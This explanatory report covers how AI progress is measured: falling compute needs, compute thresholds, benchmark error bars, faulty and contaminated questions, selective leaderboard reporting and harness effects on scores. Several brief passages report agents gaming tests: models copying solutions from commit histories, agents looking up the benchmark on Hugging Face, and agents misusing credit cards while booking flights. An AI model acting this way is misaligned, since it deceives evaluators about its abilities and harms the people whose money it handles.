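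Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the training compute needed to reach a given capability score falls by a factor of about 6 each year, with a range from 1 to 50. The estimate uses the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues to compare how much compute models released at different times needed to reach the same score. Because benchmarks test finished models, the estimate also includes improvements in post-training. The very wide range is understandable, since companies rarely publish their compute and the relationship between compute and score has to be estimated from few models.

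A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published the highest figures, 16 to 60 times a year, also in December 2025. These figures refer to catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model has reached. Later developers can copy published methods and train on the leading models' outputs, so they should need far less compute than the first developer to reach that capability. The estimate is therefore relevant to how fast a capability spreads, but it does not show that the leaders' own methods improve at that rate.

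These differences become very large over a few years. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, about five times the compute used to train GPT-4. Suppose a company had trained a model with that amount, using the best methods of the time. The next table shows how much compute it would take to train an equally capable model in December 2026, about 3.1 years later.

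| Assumed progress per year | Total reduction | Compute needed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | about 30 times | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6 times | about 260 times | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 16 times (catch-up) | about 5,400 times | 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 60 times (catch-up) | about 330,000 times | 3 × 10^20 FLOP |

The last row is hard to believe, and catch-up progress is unlikely to continue at that rate for three years. But even at 3 times a year, the model would now be at a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Together with the 30-fold reduction in computation, that would cut the cost by a factor of about 80, from $70 million to less than $1 million. A threshold that once singled out a few rich companies would no longer do so for that level of capability.

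All of these calculations assume steady progress, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested individual innovations and found that two changes produced most of the measured gain. At 2023 compute levels, 72% of it (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing the older LSTM design with the transformer, which modern language models use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between parameters and data. The gains were much smaller in small models, totaling only 7.9 times for models with about the same loss as a transformer trained on 10^15 FLOP.

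Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' average therefore includes the one-time gain from the switch to transformers, which dates from 2017, so 3 times a year may be too high for pre-training since 2023. But the reasoning methods of 2024 brought another jump, which Epoch AI estimates was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute on its own. The 30-fold figure is plausible as a total, but it is too imprecise for setting a threshold to two significant figures.

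A regulator that wants a compute threshold to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability has to lower it as methods improve. But the threshold has to rise if its purpose is to identify frontier models, because these are now trained with more compute than in 2023.

### Distillation, reuse and long training

A distilled model, or student, is trained on the answers of a larger model, its teacher. It can be more capable than its training compute suggests because those answers are often better training material than ordinary text. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a student nearly as capable as its teacher. Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would partly restore the link between compute and capability, but one teacher can have many students, and each student's total would then be at least as large as the teacher's.

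A company can also start from an existing model and fine-tune it, reuse some of its parts, or enlarge it and continue training. The compute that the company itself uses is then a poor guide to what the new model can do, because most of its capability comes from earlier work.

Long training runs also weaken the link between training compute and capability. For any amount of compute, some combination of parameters and training tokens gives the lowest loss. Developers often choose a smaller model and train it on much more text than that, because a smaller model is cheaper to run for millions of users. The result is less capable than another model could have been with the same training compute. Two models trained with 10^25 FLOP can therefore differ in capability even if their developers used equally good data and methods.

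*Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that training compute does not determine capability at the frontier. One of his reasons is the prediction, made in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) and other works, that extra inference compute will let models below a threshold match those above it. He would still keep training compute as a preliminary screen.

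### How many models are above the thresholds

In July 2024, Hooker wrote that no deployed model met the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP and that only a handful would exceed the European threshold of 10^25. Within a year, Epoch AI had counted at least 30 models above the European threshold.

One forecast based on current trends has a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% confidence interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 FLOP (45 to 148). The projection of 357 models above 10^25 FLOP that Sexton quotes runs to 2030, so the two do not necessarily conflict. Both depend on databases that omit some models and contain only estimates of compute for many others.

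If these forecasts are roughly right, most models above either threshold will soon be well behind the frontier. By contrast, the number of models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run is forecast to stay between 14 and 16. All of these counts may miss some of the most capable models, because distillation or better post-training kept their compute low.

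## What can a benchmark score show about which model is ahead?

Training compute can no longer be used to rank the leading models reliably, so most comparisons rely on benchmarks. The model with the higher score is often better, but a lead can also come from luck, errors in the questions, questions that were in a model's training data, or a developer's choice of which results to publish.

### How a benchmark is built and scored

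*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark's tasks and scoring rule as a stand-in for some ability. GSM8K, an older test, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are school word problems, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches the correct one.

FrontierMath works in much the same way but uses far harder problems, which professional mathematicians wrote for it. Its top level, Tier 4, has 43 research-level problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a model may reason and run Python code, using up to a million tokens per problem. It then submits a short program that outputs its answer, and gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. Epoch AI has published two of the problems as examples, so its scores cover the other 41.

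SWE-bench tests programming with tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each task is a reported problem that a programmer later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own solution. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and everything else still works. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks for faults and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. The later SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, 731 of them public.

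Chatbot Arena, a public website now called simply Arena, has no fixed questions. Visitors type whatever they like, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used for ranking players in sports and games:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, and one that leads by 17 points should win about 52%.

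### How large a lead has to be

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its designers could have asked, and a different selection might have suited another model better. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score, which measures how much the score would typically vary between samples, is:

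standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error for a model that scores 90% on 43 problems is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 43), or about 4.6 percentage points. On the 41 private problems, it is 4.7. If two such models answer separate samples of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times as large, or about 6.5 points. A lead is significant at the 95% level if it is at least 1.96 times this standard error, or about 13 points. Two equally good models would differ by that much about one time in 20.

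Usually, however, both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. A paired comparison measures the difference between the models on each question, which cancels out much of the luck in the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of the paired difference was about the same as that of a single model's score. A standard error of that size reduces the necessary lead from 13 points to about 9.

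The table applies Miller's formula and Wang's rule of thumb to four benchmarks, assuming each model answers every question once. HumanEval is an older programming test.

| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Standard error | Lead needed, separate samples | Lead needed, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 41 | 90% | 4.7 | 13.0 | 9.2 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 50% | 3.9 | 10.8 | 7.7 |
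| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 80% | 1.8 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 80% | 1.5 | 4.1 | 2.9 |

The figures for Tier 4 are too low, because the formulas work well only with more questions. An exact version of the paired test counts only the problems that one model solved and the other failed. If the models are equally good, each of these problems is like a coin toss. Five tosses will all favour the same model one time in 16, and six will do so one time in 32. The smallest significant lead is therefore six problems out of 41, or nearly 15 points, and it is significant only if the leading model solved every problem that the other did.

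Running each model several times and averaging the scores helps more. Models give different answers on different attempts, which adds noise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on an earlier set of 48 problems. The model solved six problems each time, but only four were the same. Averaging many runs removes most of this noise. On HumanEval, Wang found that pairing alone reduced the necessary lead from 11 points to 8, and adding averaging reduced it to between 2 and 4. Averaging does not remove the uncertainty from the choice of questions, and repeated runs are expensive for a model that uses a million tokens per problem.

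Readers of a launch announcement can rarely do a paired comparison, because it requires each model's result on every question and companies usually publish only the percentages. The published standard errors can also be too small. On a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that the true errors were up to three times as large, because questions about the same passage are not independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical reported standard errors are 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true errors about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

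### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-5 Pro reached 13% later that year, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. After Epoch AI corrected the problems in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (40 of the 41 problems). It then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

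No later model can beat Astra's score by more than one problem. The benchmark also cannot establish that Astra is ahead of Claude Fable 5, which solved 36. If Astra solved everything that Fable 5 did and four more, the exact test puts the chance of a result that lopsided between equally good models at one in eight. Astra may well be the better mathematician, but showing that would require repeated runs or harder problems.

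Tier 4 was not much better at separating the leading models when it was new. A score of 5% meant two or three solved problems, and GPT-5 Pro's later record was one problem ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a lead that Epoch AI called not statistically significant. The benchmark could separate the leading models well only while their scores were neither very low nor very high, which was less than a year.

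Other tests are also saturated. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, a page that compares an older Meta model with its rivals, lists best scores of 95% on SimpleBench, 96% on ARC-AGI-2 and 99% on ARC-AGI-1. Llama 4 Maverick itself scores 28%, 0% and 4% on them. A saturated benchmark can therefore help to show whether a model is anywhere near the frontier, but not which of the leading models is best.

### Faulty questions

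Hard questions are also hard to check. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human experts checked them, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. If all 19 faults had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a mathematician who made no mistakes would have scored 62%.

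Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings similar. The corrections explain only part of the rise in scores since July 2025, because GPT-5.4 Pro had already reached 38% on the old set. Still, scores from before and after June 2026 are not comparable. A rule that counted every model above, say, 50% as a frontier model would have covered more models after the corrections, even though the models had not changed.

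Errors can affect some models more than others. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a fault in the grading program, found in January 2026, that had marked correct answers to one problem as wrong. Fixing it gave an extra point to GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2, all OpenAI models. That point equalled GPT-5 Pro's lead over Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

In programming benchmarks, the usual problem is the hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One task asked for a change to a diagram tool, but its tests failed any solution that lacked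 a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task did not ask for. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests also covered two other bugs that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that OpenAI chose because o3 had trouble with them, and faulty tasks are much more common among those than in the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so further improvement could raise scores only a little.

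OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all public tasks), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. That is a share of all the public tasks, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified. The estimate could be too low because nobody reviewed the tasks the filter passed.

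Some of the faults in SWE-bench Pro make scores too high. For 9.4% of the tasks, the fault human reviewers chose most often was weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass. The remaining faulty tasks, about a quarter of the benchmark, had overly strict tests or unclear or misleading instructions. A model that failed all of these remaining tasks would score about 75% at most, but the best models had reached 80.3%. They must have passed some of them by guessing what the tests required, or by remembering or finding the original solution.

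### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data. The model may then score well by recalling answers it could not have worked out. Contamination is hard to avoid when the tasks come from public websites, which AI companies also use for training.

One sign of contamination is success on tasks that should be nearly impossible. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 such tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One task's tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter was added around version 4.1 of the software, which it could have learned from the published release notes. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months. This does not prove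 that the rise came from contamination, because GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the tasks by guessing well.

Auditors can also try to make a model repeat the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the task and the official solution, and could use up to 15 turns to draw out details it had not given away. A second model judged how much the responses revealed, and OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5 had leaked too much itself.

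All three models reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 gave the exact code change for one task after seeing a short piece of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its solution when given little more than the task's identification number. This is strong evidence that the models had seen at least some of the tasks in training. OpenAI did not estimate how many points each model had gained from this, and if they all gained about the same, their order would still be correct. OpenAI has a commercial interest in how people compare its models with its rivals', although here it published evidence against its own model too.

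A third method compares a model's scores on questions its developer could have seen with its scores on questions the developer could not have seen. FrontierMath allows this comparison because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the withheld problems, the opposite of what contamination would produce. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. Tier 4 has so few problems that the method would detect only a large effect there.

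A model can also find an answer during the test, even if the tasks were kept out of its training data. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

Keeping questions private is the best protection, but it makes a benchmark harder for outsiders to check. The errors in FrontierMath went uncorrected for more than a year, perhaps partly because few people could see the questions.

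### Selective reporting

A developer can gain a place on a leaderboard by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this practice on Chatbot Arena. They combined records of about 2 million contests between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected contests from the website in early 2025 and traced the unreleased, anonymous models in them to their developers. Meta had 27 of these models in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. They found none from academic laboratories.

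Publishing only the best of many scores biases the result upward even if the versions are identical, because the highest score usually belongs to the luckiest version. To test this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about plus or minus 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. The best of 27 identical copies would on average score roughly 20 points, or two standard errors, too high.

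Arena replied that the two scores' margins of error overlapped, so there was no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but it also means the leaderboard could not reliably rank the four models with scores in between.

Arena also objected to a simulation in the paper, because Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. This criticism seems fair, especially since one part of the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and another reports about 50 points from testing 20. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks as new votes arrive. This does not contradict my rough figure of 20 points, which applies to the smaller numbers of votes in the Aya experiment.

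More votes reduce the effect of luck on a score, but they don't remove a real difference in what voters like. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had done about equally well in Cohere's internal tests. The two versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Arena sees this kind of testing as a benefit because it helps companies find their best model. But the version that voters prefer is not necessarily the more capable one. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on more data from Chatbot Arena, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test that closely tracks the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain on the real leaderboard could be different.

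The two groups also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say that only some companies knew they could test many versions privately. Arena says that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any provider may submit as many versions as the site can handle. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would label the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. The new votes would remove most of the luck from the score, but companies could still choose their best result and leave the others unpublished. The software developer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response skipped over this problem.

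Llama 4 is the best-known case of a leaderboard score that came from a different model than the one released to the public. In April 2025, Meta promoted the Arena result of Llama 4 Maverick, but acknowledged in small print, quoted by the AI Incident Database, that the version on the leaderboard was an "experimental chat version". Arena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Arena then added the publicly downloadable version. According to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, this version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one user found it in 32nd place. Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* reported that a Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated its benchmark scores.

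### Construct validity

Even a benchmark with sound questions and honest reporting may not measure the ability it is named after. Construct validity is the degree to which a test result supports claims about that ability. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers use tests to study things they cannot observe directly, such as personality.

Bean and colleagues examined how well designers of language-model benchmarks deal with this problem. They searched 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

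The designers of 27% of the benchmarks chose at least some of their questions because they were easily available. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that does not allow calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A high score on it does not show that a model can handle larger numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete tasks from real work.

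These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two of them assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review includes no papers from after 2024, so it does not cover SWE-bench Pro. But the weaknesses it describes are common enough that moderate errors in the percentages would not change the conclusion.

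The benchmarks that companies use to claim the lead each measure only part of what could make a model the most advanced. FrontierMath requires answers that a computer can check, so it tests whether a model can find the right answer, but not whether it can write a proof or choose an interesting problem. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix a described problem in existing code, which is only part of a programmer's job. Chatbot Arena measures which answers its visitors prefer, and they may not notice a mistake in an answer that sounds convincing.

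One way to check a benchmark's validity is to compare it with other benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of mathematical reasoning should give similar results, which should be distinguishable from the results of tests of other abilities. A model that leads on one mathematics benchmark but not on others may just suit that benchmark.

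Different models can also lead in different abilities. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had the highest combined score on mathematics benchmarks, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than it on software engineering, 167 to 164.

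## Why does a model's score depend on how it is tested?

Even when a benchmark's questions are sound, the same model can get very different scores. In early September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation reported that the model scored 62.7% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. A score depends not only on the model but also on its harness, its tools, how much inference compute it may use and how points are awarded. Changing any of these can change which model ranks first.

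### The games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the controls, rules and goal by experimenting. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that people with no prior knowledge had solved all 135 games, while the best frontier model at launch in March 2026 scored 0.37%.

The scoring rule rewards players who learn quickly. For each level, the score is:

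level score = (human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that finishes a level in 100 actions when a person needed 10 gets 1% for that level, and a model that needs 20 gets 25%. If the rule counted only finished levels, both would get full marks. At launch, the human action count came from the second-best of ten first-time players, a demanding standard for people too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Astra's 62.7% therefore does not mean it failed 37% of the games.

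### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can write notes and carry them through a game, but it loses its private reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, this harness keeps the private reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary.

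ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Difference in points | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
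| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The two headline scores come from runs at different levels of reasoning effort. When both runs used the same level, the Provider Adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter than at maximum effort without it.

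In games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it also used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster with the adapter, probably because a model without its earlier reasoning has to work out much of the game again before every move. ARC Prize runs each test once, so small differences in the table, such as 98.6% against 99.9%, may be due to chance.

### Equal conditions or the product people use

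ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the like-for-like comparison because every model gets the same interface and must decide for itself what to remember. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under these conditions. It defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

OpenAI had argued for the other approach in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, and ChatGPT and Codex let them do so. A test that discards the reasoning therefore measures the model under conditions that few customers will encounter.

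OpenAI's argument is convincing for someone deciding which product to buy. It also shows that an identical interface can suit one model better than another. The Standard harness lowers the score of a model trained to rely on its retained reasoning much more than that of a model trained to write good notes. However, if every company chooses its own settings, part of any difference between two scores will come from the companies' software.

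François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, has accepted a compromise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings available to every developer using the model. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered it acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

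OpenAI claimed in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model had reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9%, which is true when it is tested with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared this score with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol got with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the real world.

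Mixing harnesses also affects later comparisons. ARC Prize's *Results* lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model. GPT-6's 99.95% matches its Provider Adapter score, while GPT-5.6's 7.78% is its Standard score. The listed score rose 13-fold from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6, but with the same harness it rose eightfold. By late November 2026, the list gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 used a provider adapter, and the other two probably did as well. If so, the benchmark is saturated with provider adapters, though the Standard harness might still separate these models.

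### When a better harness changes the order

Two models can be hard to rank when their harnesses differ, as with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 led ARC Prize's tests in July with 30.2%, while Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI then switched on retained reasoning and compaction, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI said this put Sol ahead.

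The claim compared scores on different games. Sol's 38.3% came from the public set, while Opus 5's 30.2% came from the Semi-Private set, which ARC Prize does not publish and uses to test frontier models. There is no simple way to convert one score into the other. ARC Prize describes the public games as harder in general, yet Sol did better on them than on the Semi-Private games in the official harness. The 30.2% may also understate what Opus 5 can do, because the short testing window allowed a run at only one level of effort, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

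Others then improved the harness for Opus 5. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model completed every level with Strands Agents' open-source harness, and TNW reports that it did the same with a harness from Nvidia. Strands Agents was promoting its own software, so its figure deserves some caution. But these results make it plausible that much of Astra's lead over Opus 5 in the Standard harness, 62.7% to 30.2%, would disappear if both models had the best harnesses available.

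A harness can also contain part of the solution. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had handcrafted the harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize once built as much human knowledge as it could into a harness, and its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 95.3% for that harness on the public games. OpenClaw, a harness that ARC Prize adapted to play the games, scored 5.2% on the same set. The leaderboard's scores are mostly self-reported, but the gap illustrates why Chollet excludes harnesses made for the benchmark. Some of the credit for a high score with such a harness belongs to the people who studied the games.

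A model's score also depends on which tools it can use. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize regards the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and does not compare it directly with that of its human testers, who had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad. In a programming benchmark, by contrast, it would be odd to forbid running code, because programmers routinely do it.

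A good system can make up for a weaker model. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and that all the winning systems were open-source and could run offline. So Tufa Labs' system did not depend on a closed model such as Astra. Its score is higher than Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness, although the competition used a different set of games.

### How much compute the model may use

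Extra inference compute can allow longer reasoning or more attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The extra attempts help only if the model, the harness or a person can identify the correct one.

Such gains can be expensive. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 82.8% on the public tasks of an earlier ARC benchmark when it produced 6 samples per task, and 91.5% when it produced 1,024. About 170 times as many samples added less than 9 points. A table that listed only the higher score would make o3 look better than a rival tested on a smaller budget, even if the two would score the same at equal cost.

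Budgets matter most when models can barely solve the problems. FrontierMath Erdős contains 68 open mathematical problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two within the benchmark's fixed budget and reportedly five across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in compute. The larger number is relevant to whether an AI model can solve such problems at all. A comparison with another model should count only the two solved within the budget, unless the other model also had the extra attempts, because the three additional solutions would otherwise reflect the testers' spending as much as the models' abilities.

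ARC Prize has a budget rule too, but has not applied it consistently. Its testing policy caps the cost of each run on the Semi-Private set at $10,000, yet all twelve Astra runs cost more, and the most expensive cost nearly five times as much. If ARC Prize had enforced the cap, Astra would have had no complete result on either harness.

### All-or-nothing scoring and partial credit

OSWorld 2.0 tests how well models operate a computer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% on it when only fully completed tasks earned points. OpenAI's second post titled *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for Astra, but with partial credit. Because the scoring rules differ, the 52-point gap does not measure the difference in ability between the two models, though Astra may well be better.

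Whether a benchmark gives partial credit can reverse the order of two models. On a benchmark of ten tasks with ten steps each, one model might complete eight steps of every task but never finish any, so it would score 80% with partial credit and 0% without. Another might finish four tasks and complete no steps of the other six, so it would score 40% either way. The first model would be more useful to someone who can complete the remaining steps, and the second to someone who wants the model to work unsupervised.

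Two scores are easier to interpret when the same scoring rule is used for both. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0, about 7 points less than Astra, and estimates that Sol took roughly 75 minutes per task while Astra took 40. Testers also have to decide how to score cheating, a problem that the testing organisation METR faces when it calculates time horizons.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

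Testing one model at a time makes it hard to separate the effects of the model, the harness and the budget. To try to separate them, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) built common evaluation software for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* and used it to test agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with the help of a harness. They compared nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service, and varied the harness as well as the model. The project included 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000.

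More reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the comparisons, so the highest setting is not always the best way to test a model, even though it usually costs more. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. In ARC Prize's Astra results, more effort mostly helped with the Standard harness but made little difference with the Provider Adapter.

Kapoor and colleagues also used language models to help read the records of what the agents had done. They found problems that a success rate alone would not have shown. Some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, instead of solving the task. Others had misused credit cards while booking flights.

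Repeating this design with the leading models of late 2026 on long tasks would be expensive. The average run in Kapoor and colleagues' study cost less than $2, but ARC Prize spent between $17,000 and $50,000 each time it tested Astra on the Semi-Private games.

### Why a low score is only a lower bound

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, which includes finding a suitable harness, prompt, set of tools and level of effort. Poor elicitation lowers the score, so the result is a lower bound on what the model can do. Changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games. Its original score of 13.3% had looked like evidence that it was bad at learning unfamiliar rules.

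Lower bounds cannot rank models, because a model shown to score at least 30% in one test may still be better than a rival shown to score at least 38% in another. A low score is also weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, especially if its safeguards made it refuse some of the tasks. High scores can mislead too, for example because of contamination or a harness that contains the answers.

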